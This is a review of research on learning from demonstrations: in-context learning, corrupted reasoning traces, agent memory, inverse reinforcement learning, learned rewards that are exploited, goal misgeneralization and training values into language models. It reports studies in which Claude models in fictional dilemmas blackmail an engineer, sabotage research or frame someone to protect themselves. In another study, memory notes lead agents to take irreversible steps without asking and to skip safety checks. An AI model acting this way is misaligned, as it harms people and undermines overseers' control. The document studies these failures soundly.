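A robot policy often needs dozens of demonstrations and a round of fine-tuning to take on a new task. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, can often do so from a few examples typed above the question. To sort film reviews, for instance, one can write out some reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then add an unlabelled one and let the model continue. This is called *in-context learning*. The examples change the model's output, but its weights stay the same. With k examples, each consisting of an input and a label, the answer for a new input x is the most probable label:

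$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

The examples in a prompt are just text for the model to continue, whereas training on them would fit a rule that links reviews to labels. It isn't obvious which properties of the examples affect the model's answer.

### Examples with the wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that the labels in the examples could be wrong without doing much harm. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, 16 examples at a time and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points and were usually still well above those with no examples.

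Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the ordinary way. Examples that listed only inputs or only labels were no better than no examples.

These models therefore seem to have used the examples mainly to identify the task and relied on pretraining for the rule. A policy cloned from random labels would learn to answer at random, whereas GPT-3 already associated praise with "positive".

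Some effects are much larger than the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a financial news dataset. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them are right by chance when there are two possible labels. Flipped labels, where every positive review is marked negative, are a harder test because they consistently contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

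Four papers from 2025 report mixed results with flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that small models can't flip the meaning of their labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, prompting alone did very badly when yes and no answers were swapped, and fine-tuning did much better. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that every model tested learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, including models with little more than a billion parameters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found that a model did adopt flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. Pretraining thus seems to act like the steep starting odds in the section on numbers of demonstrations, which examples can overcome, though a handful may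 not be enough.

### Two rules that fit equally well

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule a model follows when the examples fit more than one. In one prompt, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, while those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on reviews for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

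When the examples fit more than one rule, two versions of GPT-3 both strongly favored sentiment over most alternatives, such as topic or length. They differed on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The base version tended to rely on shallow cues, such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions favored the intended rule. The same ambiguous examples can therefore teach different rules to different models.

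The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule by replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only that rule. In the instruction-trained version, these eight exceptions to the more usual rule raised use of the less usual one from 30.5% to only 51.6% on average. By comparison, the Bayesian learner in the earlier section dropped a rule after three exceptions, even though it had assigned that rule 100 times the probability of the alternative.

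Naming the rule sometimes worked better than demonstrating it. One alternative rule was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction. Labels naming the two genres raised the use of that rule from 28.7% to 95.5%, while the eight clarifying examples raised it to only 66.0%. Meaningful labels didn't help when the rule was about sentence length. These models are long out of date, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

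### Copying a coincidence from the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four examples and planted a spurious cue by ending every example of one class with an irrelevant word or with the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same ending to test sentences from the other class. On film reviews, the accuracy of the largest model, OPT-13B, fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the word and to 62.3% with the sentence. When the examples didn't contain the cue, adding it to test sentences changed accuracy by less than four points, so the ending itself did little harm.

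Larger models generally lost more accuracy, which the researchers call a reverse scaling trend. On product reviews with the planted sentence, however, OPT-13B lost 35 points, while the three smaller OPT models lost 49 to 59. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about today's models.

In a prompt with eight examples, planting the sentence in one example did more harm than planting it in four. A learner that counted coincidences would be harmed more by four. The result may arise because language models tend to continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text.

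Newer models that write out their reasoning can copy whole steps from an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a worked example that splits the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible. Each group of digits adds up to about 18. The new question also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked about divisibility by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

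The paper treats this as a mistake because the model skipped the test for divisibility by 11. But if the number uses each digit once, the conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36, and the sums of two groups of four digits can differ by a multiple of 11 only if both sums are 18. So the model may have reached a true statement by copying, and checking only that statement would not reveal the copying.

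### Learning a stronger model's style

Developers also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is behavioural cloning with text as the action. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations from the web. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers in blind comparisons rating about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

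Training a model to imitate ChatGPT did little or nothing to improve its results on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and more imitation data didn't help. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitating model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right while the other was completely wrong.

ChatGPT's answers were often correct and confidently laid out, but the layout didn't make them correct. The imitator learned the layout, and the crowd workers apparently took it as a sign of quality. The researchers argue that the data were far too small to supply the knowledge ChatGPT had gained in pretraining, so a bias toward style doesn't fully explain the imitator's failure to match ChatGPT's content. When they trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers of the kind used in the test,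 accuracy improved greatly and approached ChatGPT's.

### Reasoning traces with the wrong content

Current reasoning models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, and smaller models can learn to do the same. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct traces from a stronger model. They then repeated the training with damaged traces. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests.

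| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" at risk of removal, all removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

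Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. A simpler explanation for the digit results is that the model may have learned correct arithmetic from noisy examples. When 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random digit is sometimes right, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will still be right. When all the digits are random, the correct one is no more likely than any other, and the score collapses.

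In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using 500,000 mazes with solutions. Some models also learned from traces of A\*, a standard search algorithm that lists each square it examines. Other models learned from mazes paired with traces from different mazes, so the trace had no link to the problem.

On new mazes of the same kind, models trained on solutions alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained on matching traces and 83.3% for models trained on swapped traces. On a second type of maze, which could contain loops, models trained on swapped traces succeeded 89.1% of the time and those trained on matching traces 56.2%. None of the traces that the swapped-trace models produced was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

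Each swapped maze trace was coherent from start to finish, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one trace. This difference may explain why steps from other problems made their model worse than no training at all (the last row of the table) but didn't hurt the maze models in the same way. The maze models were also less accurate when only some of their traces were swapped than when none or all were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency helps, rather than correctness, because a model trained on a mixture can't learn whether to use the trace or ignore it.

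### Useless, harmless or a hidden cause?

A copied step that seems pointless may be useless, or harmless, or a cause of success that nobody had recognised. The evidence of uselessness is strongest for words like "wait". Removing every sentence that contained them lowered scores by only 3.3 points, although one of the four tests has just 30 questions, so small differences are unreliable. Using the words more often wasn't enough to raise scores either. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used them 45 times as often as before and scored slightly lower. Models trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of their answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

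Even if such a habit doesn't change the answer, it takes time and computing power. Training on long traces raised the average response on the hardest test from 825 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15,902. The habit can also mislead people who read the traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating them as a record of thought.

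The maze results are the best evidence for a hidden cause. The content of the swapped traces was unrelated to the maze, yet training with them raised success from 10% to 83%. A cook who recites a rhyme while an egg boils may find that other words work just as well but that the egg is undercooked without any, because reciting the rhyme measured the cooking time. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes something similar for language models. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a trace can carry the state of a calculation whatever its words mean in English.

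The traces might instead have helped mainly during training, by giving the network more maze-related text to predict. Distinguishing these explanations would require preventing a trained model from writing its trace and checking whether it still finds the path. A step can look useless when researchers change its contents, even if removing it would hurt performance.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the steps more valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues used such rewards to further train the models for the second type of maze, success with matching traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those successes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

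### Agents that repeat themselves

A language-model *agent* uses tools such as web search in a series of turns, so its earlier outputs affect what it does next. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, cloned small agents from successful runs of GPT-4.1. The clones often got stuck, for example by repeating almost the same failed search. The researchers scored each turn by its similarity to the most similar earlier turn:

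$$S_i=\max_{j<i}\ \text{sim}(h_i\oplus a_i,\;h_j\oplus a_j)$$

Here h is the agent's written reasoning, a is its action, and ⊕ joins the two. A score of 1 means exact repetition. The clones' scores were well above GPT-4.1's and sometimes approached 0.9. Scores were highest for smaller models and in longer runs.

GPT-4.1's runs contained much less repetition, so the clones had not simply copied it from them. The repetition looks more like the copycat problem, since a clone's failed attempts fill its prompt and make another similar attempt more likely. Cao and colleagues reduced the repetition and raised success rates by also training the clones on their own runs and penalizing the more repetitive runs more heavily. Forbidding exact repeats may not be enough. In the worst case in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a small model made the same failing call six times, and when the software banned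 repeats, the model made the same call with bits of the error message attached.

Successful demonstrations sometimes contain useless steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained coding agents on runs that had passed every test, including runs partly produced by the learner itself. Some of these runs contained long stretches of reading files in small chunks, and training on them could severely degrade performance. The researchers therefore discarded any run with the same action three times in a row or with 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands.

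### Superstitions in an agent's own notes

Many agents now write notes after a task and read them before the next one, which lets them imitate their own past behavior. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose notes included a routine of clicking to the next page until a "suitable item" appeared, but did not define "suitable". Deleting that routine led to more successful purchases in fewer steps, although the agent still failed most of the time.

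*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn chance results into rules when they write lessons from past runs. Eleven models each saw a log of two tools, one that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and one that had worked in 50–70%. In some cases, the better tool had just failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool.

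With that lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Yet one more failure is almost no evidence against a tool that has worked in 162 of 180 runs, since it only lowers the success rate from 90% to 89.5%. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent, so some models may have reasonably suspected a continuing fault. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and small or absent in the other five, which were from Anthropic and OpenAI.

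Skinner's account of superstition depends on lucky successes, but here a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. The instructions for writing lessons may explain the difference. After a failure, they called for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which encourages the model to recommend a change even if the choice was sound. When a single instruction covered both outcomes and allowed the model to recommend no change, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

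A mistaken rule can also affect the later runs that an agent uses to write new rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this pattern, but the associations don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Agents that kept only records of past runs did better than agents that kept only rules in seven of nine comparisons. A design that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it did better still in all nine.

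Notes that were accurate when written can still be dangerous. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), notes from harmless sessions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to take unsafe actions in 35–81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with almost none without the notes. The agents had kept a procedure but not the conditions that made it sensible, so they took irreversible steps without asking the user and sometimes skipped safety checks.

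One remedy is to record those conditions. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) adds to each skill a description of when it applies and when it doesn't. To check that the agent used this information, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but blocked the model's attention to the description when it chose a tool. This multiplied the odds of the model preferring the wrong tool by about 30 (an increase of 3.45 on a logarithmic scale). Blocking a random stretch of text of the same length didn't have this effect.

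## How do small demonstration sets distort the values a learner infers?

An agent that knows what a procedure is for can work out when to skip it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner tries to infer that purpose from an expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the learner looks for a policy with a high total score. In the inverse problem, the learner looks for a reward function that would explain what the expert did.

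A learner who knows the demonstrator's goal can go beyond the demonstrations. A house guest who works out that the host opens the window to air the kitchen can leave it shut after making a salad, or switch on an extractor fan instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a machine with an inferred goal can outperform the person it learned from, and that people can inspect a goal more easily than a policy.

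Many goals can explain the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good, including the expert's. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the expert's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but a reward for opening the window for its own sake still scores very well by that criterion.

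Watching the host for longer doesn't necessarily help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They offer a solution for experts whose choices include a particular kind of randomness. This randomness is informative because how often an expert picks the worse option depends on how much worse it is.

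### Red things or fruit?

Suppose an expert chooses between pairs of objects, and a learner considers two explanations equally likely. Either the expert values red things, each worth 2 points, or the expert values fruit, also worth 2 points each. The expert chooses by a logistic rule, where r is the number of points:

$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Under this rule, when one option is worth 2 points more than the other, the expert picks it 88% of the time. The table shows what the learner should conclude from a single choice.

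| The expert's choice | Chance if the expert values red | Chance if the expert values fruit | Probability of "fruit" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fruit over a grey stone | 88% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Green fruit over a grey stone | 50% | 88% | 0.64 |
| Green fruit over a red stone | 12% | 88% | 0.88 |

If a learner starts with a 0.50 probability that a demonstrator values fruit rather than the color red, seeing the demonstrator choose green fruit over a red stone three times raises that probability to 0.998. A thousand choices of red fruit over a grey stone would leave it at 0.50, because either value would lead to the same choice. A learner whose demonstrations all involve red apples therefore has only its starting odds to go on.

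The 0.998 also depends on the learner considering the right explanations. Suppose it adds a third, that the expert values only *red fruit*, and starts with all three equally likely. The same three choices raise "fruit" to just 0.84 and leave "red fruit" at 0.15. Someone who likes only red fruit would be indifferent between a green apple and a red stone, so picking the apple three times isn't very surprising.

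### When the expert makes mistakes

The logistic rule assumes that the expert usually picks the better option. To make that assumption explicit, we can multiply the difference in points by a number β, which measures how reliably the expert does so. When β is 1, the rule is unchanged. When β is 0, the expert chooses at random, and when β is −1, the expert tends to pick the worse option. An expert who likes fruit and has a β of 1 therefore makes exactly the same choices as one who dislikes fruit and has a β of −1, so a learner can't tell them apart however many choices it sees.

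Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including that person's biases and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the goal.

The family that cut the ends off its roasts behaved in a way that several explanations fit equally well. The sensible one is that they wanted a good dinner and thought the cutting helped. But they might instead have had no preferences at all and cut the meat out of habit, loved cutting roasts and been perfectly rational about it, or hated cutting roasts and always done whatever they hated most.

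Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations favours the silly ones, because each is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while the sensible explanation must also include what the family wanted and where its reasoning went wrong. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so the argument applies only to "reasonable" languages. Watching the family in many kitchens doesn't help either, because it can settle the goals of an expert who always acts optimally but not of one who may be making mistakes.

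Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a learner that observes only behaviour. People are much better at inferring each other's values, which Armstrong and Mindermann think is because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A machine also needs an assumption about mistakes. The common assumption that experts are right apart from random slips works badly for superstitions, because a superstitious expert makes the same mistake every time. A learner that expects only random slips will treat the repetition as strong evidence that the expert values the ritual.

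An expert's false beliefs cause the same confusion. Suppose the expert picks a red wax apple over a green pear. A learner that ignores the expert's beliefs assigns a probability of 0.88 to the expert valuing red things. But an expert who wants fruit might have mistaken the wax apple for a real one. If the learner assigns an even chance to that mistake, the probability that the expert values red things falls to 0.74.

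To find out whether an expert who chose an apple over a pear wanted fruit or likes red things, somebody can tell the expert that the apple is wax. An expert who wants fruit will usually switch to the pear, while one who likes red things will usually keep the apple. The rival explanations of overimitation differ in the same way, since one attributes it to a wrong belief and the other to a different goal. An imitator that learns a useless tap as a goal in itself will keep tapping even after it finds out that tapping does nothing.

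### Learned rewards that pass their tests

Comparing two attempts at a task is often easier than demonstrating it. *Preference-based reward learning* applies the logistic rule to whole runs, where r is a run's total reward. It adjusts a network until the network's rewards predict which run people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification, in which a learner infers a reward function that fits the expert's behaviour or preferences but rewards the wrong thing. In their simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target (Reacher), or a robot had to spoon-feed a person (Feeding) or scratch an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). They generated runs ranging from expert to random and used the task's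 true reward to label the better run in each pair, so the labels contained no errors.

The table gives the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs, followed by the success rate of the policy trained on it.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% | 99% |
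| Itch Scratching | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% | 97% |

More comparisons helped a lot in Feeding but hardly at all in the other tasks. The largest set consists of every possible pair among 324 runs, so it holds less information than the number of comparisons suggests. In all three tasks, with the most data, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain the failures.

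In the Feeding task, where a robot brings food to a person's mouth, the spoon approached from the front in most training runs. A reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the head fits those runs as well as a reward for moving it closer to the mouth. But the first reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth. If it rises by one point per centimetre, a spoon 10 centimetres past the mouth scores 10 points more than one that delivers the food. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

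The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training runs, rotation speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The arm could spin much faster than it ever did in those runs, so spinning could earn more reward from the network than reaching the target.

A mistake in a learned reward can do more damage than a mistake in a cloned action. Cloning trains a policy to match what the expert did, while reinforcement learning trains it to get the highest score, which may occur exactly where the reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for straying from the training data, but the policies got worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the penalty too.

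Removing irrelevant features from the input helped greatly in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. It didn't help in Feeding, because the distance between spoon and mouth matters to the true reward and the network had only learned the wrong direction for its effect. Leaving out relevant features did a lot of harm. In a separate comparison on Feeding, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network's input included what happened to the food, and 4% when it didn't, bringing the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilling the food. A policy with the same limited input but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the goal and not for carrying it out.

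Larger reward networks didn't reliably help. They sometimes did worse with few comparisons, and performance improved steadily with size only on Feeding with the most data. In one case, the larger network matched the true reward more closely than the smaller one on the training data but less closely in the situations its policy reached.

A little label noise also caused far worse behaviour while test accuracy stayed high. A simulated user who chose between runs by the logistic rule, and so sometimes preferred the worse one, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. One reward network with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. The pairs used to measure accuracy came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs, so hardly any involved a spoon behind a head or a fast-spinning arm.

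On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with at least 7,140 comparisons. Scratching was harder to learn because it depends on the tool's position, movement and force together, and the network never learned that combination from the raw measurements. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a feature that marked each successful scratch.

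### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when it is given the reward and doesn't have to infer it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

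A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with 100,000 training levels, the agent still got a randomly placed coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline for collecting coins by accident was 55.5%, so the agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to be in its way.

Agents made similar mistakes in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from the network or the training method. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

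Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun agent's tendency to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. But a maze agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the region containing the cheese was made quite large. If only 2% of cases provide such contrast, a set of a few demonstrations will usually include none of them.

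The CoinRun agent may be pursuing the end of the level, or it may be pursuing the coin with the belief that coins are always at the end. It runs past a coin in plain view, which counts against the second explanation unless it doesn't recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralization checks whether the agent's path is more probable for something pursuing *some* reward than for an arbitrary policy. The test distinguishes a competent agent from a clumsy one, but not a wrong goal from the right goal combined with a false belief, since both can produce the same competent run to the right.

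Whether the agent has a false belief or the wrong goal affects how to fix it. Better information about where the coin is would correct a false belief but not a wrong goal. A wrong goal is also hard to identify. "Run towards a tall wall" fits the training levels as well as "run right", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour running right. They were doing inverse reinforcement learning, and had the advantage of being able to redesign the levels.

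### Training on answers or on reasons

Developers of language models also teach values by demonstration, using conversations in which an assistant behaves well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working as an agent could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

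Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always refused the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using temporary instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons. The assistant still refused every time, but training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

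An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone could have many different values. It might think blackmail is wrong, consider the plan too risky, or not have noticed the opportunity. Many of the original responses ignored the opportunity, so they gave the model little evidence about why it should refuse.

Good scores on these tests didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained by the newer methods.

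Training carried over better from a set of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This set had only 3 million tokens, against 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas, but it reduced misbehaviour in the tests just as much and gave the best overall result in the audit. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

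Reasons probably don't fully explain this result. The large set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasoned responses, yet the advice did better in the audit. The advice also covered different situations and may have contained better answers. The comparison between 15% and 3% best isolates the effect of reasons, because the dilemmas were alike and the assistant always refused, but it used the tests that the training was designed to resemble.

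In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The preferences fitted a liking for either affordable things or American things. Beforehand, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had learned from the same cheese choices, so the explanations must have caused the difference.

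The method also worked on dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues used. Documents explaining the intended values, followed by ordinary conversations demonstrating them, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

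Neither result shows that developers can reliably instil values. Seven months after both papers, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen an example in one test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour evidently depended on the name, which had accompanied good behaviour in training.

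Training aimed at specific failures can carry over further than this suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. But the agents had worked on several benchmarks at once and could discard methods that helped on only one, which is a form of contrast.

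### Explanations, corrections or contrasting cases?

The fruit example suggests what each of the three remedies can do, though no experiment described here compares them directly. A contrasting case works well when the candidate values are few and known. One choice of green fruit over a red stone multiplies the odds in favour of "fruit" by 7.4.

Now suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidate values. Even if every choice splits them in half, an expert who picks the better option 88% of the time supplies a little less than half a bit of information per choice. Identifying one value among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the learner needs about 20 such choices. If the expert instead names the value, and such statements are right 90% of the time, the learner can be 90% sure after one statement.

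This advantage is larger for language models, because they have already learned what words like "affordable" mean. A robot trained only on joint angles has not learned any words, so the label "fruit" would not help it. In experiments by Si and colleagues, naming the rule in the labels worked far better than giving clarifying examples when the rule was about a text's genre.

An explanation can pass on the explainer's mistakes. If the family had said that cutting the roast made it juicier, a learner who believed them would have picked up a false belief along with the habit. A model may also learn to recite a value without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, although the models' answers still differed depending on whether the question was about "Claude's" beliefs or "your" beliefs.

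An expert can correct a mistake without having foreseen it, by objecting when the learner acts on a wrong value. But if the learner meets only red apples, its wrong value never leads it to do anything the expert would object to. An objection can also be ambiguous, since "not that one" rules out an action without giving the reason.

Tien and colleagues tested something close to this. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled comparisons among those runs and with earlier ones, and trained the reward and the policy further. The reward was still wrong and the policy still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration. Their labels recorded only which run was better, and an expert who could say "you have gone past the mouth" would give the learner much more information.

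Adding more detailed rules can partly substitute for explaining the reasons behind them. Li and colleagues took five rules for a model's behaviour and added either an explanation of each or many detailed subrules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

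When a teacher can give only a few demonstrations, it is probably best to state the reason for the action and demonstrate cases where the most likely rival reason would lead to a different action. A grandmother who cuts the ends off her roast would explain that her pot is too small, then borrow a bigger one and cook the meat whole. In experiments by Li and colleagues, explanatory documents and demonstrations worked much better together than either did alone.

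## Which tests reveal a copied superstition, and which miss it?

The usual way to check what a policy has learned is to keep some demonstrations out of training and measure how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in them. A driving experiment shows that this check can be badly misleading.

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's navigation system. Each policy received a view of the road ahead and a computer-drawn overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's recent path. The policies then drove in eight unfamiliar places, and the game took over whenever a car got stuck for 30 seconds.

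| Overhead view | Held-out perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at the top, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log probability a policy assigns to the expert's action, so lower is better. A score of 0.989 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.834 to 43%. In the first pair, the policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision rates varied a lot between runs, but the second pair shows the same pattern.

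De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first pair as strong evidence of causal confusion, since the car's recent path shows what it has just done. The figures alone don't show which cue the policy used. To find out, someone would have to change the history shown to a trained policy, as Chuang and colleagues later did with frozen frames.

A bad held-out score is more informative than a good one. Policies that saw only the overhead view, and not the road ahead, scored between 1.38 and 1.52, which correctly indicated that they had not learned the task.

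A robot policy can also have low held-out error and still fail. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a green ball from among red ones, then compared their held-out errors with their success in 930 trials on a real arm. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower errors tended to do worse (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90 over five versions). This was partly because the errors covered movements of different lengths. But the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

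In 96% of that policy's trials, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved, so an arm at rest usually stayed at rest for a while. The held-out demonstrations began the same way, so a policy could predict those frames correctly by keeping the arm still. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although held-out error looked slightly worse. The pauses may not be the whole explanation, because the policy trained with them also started more often in brighter light.

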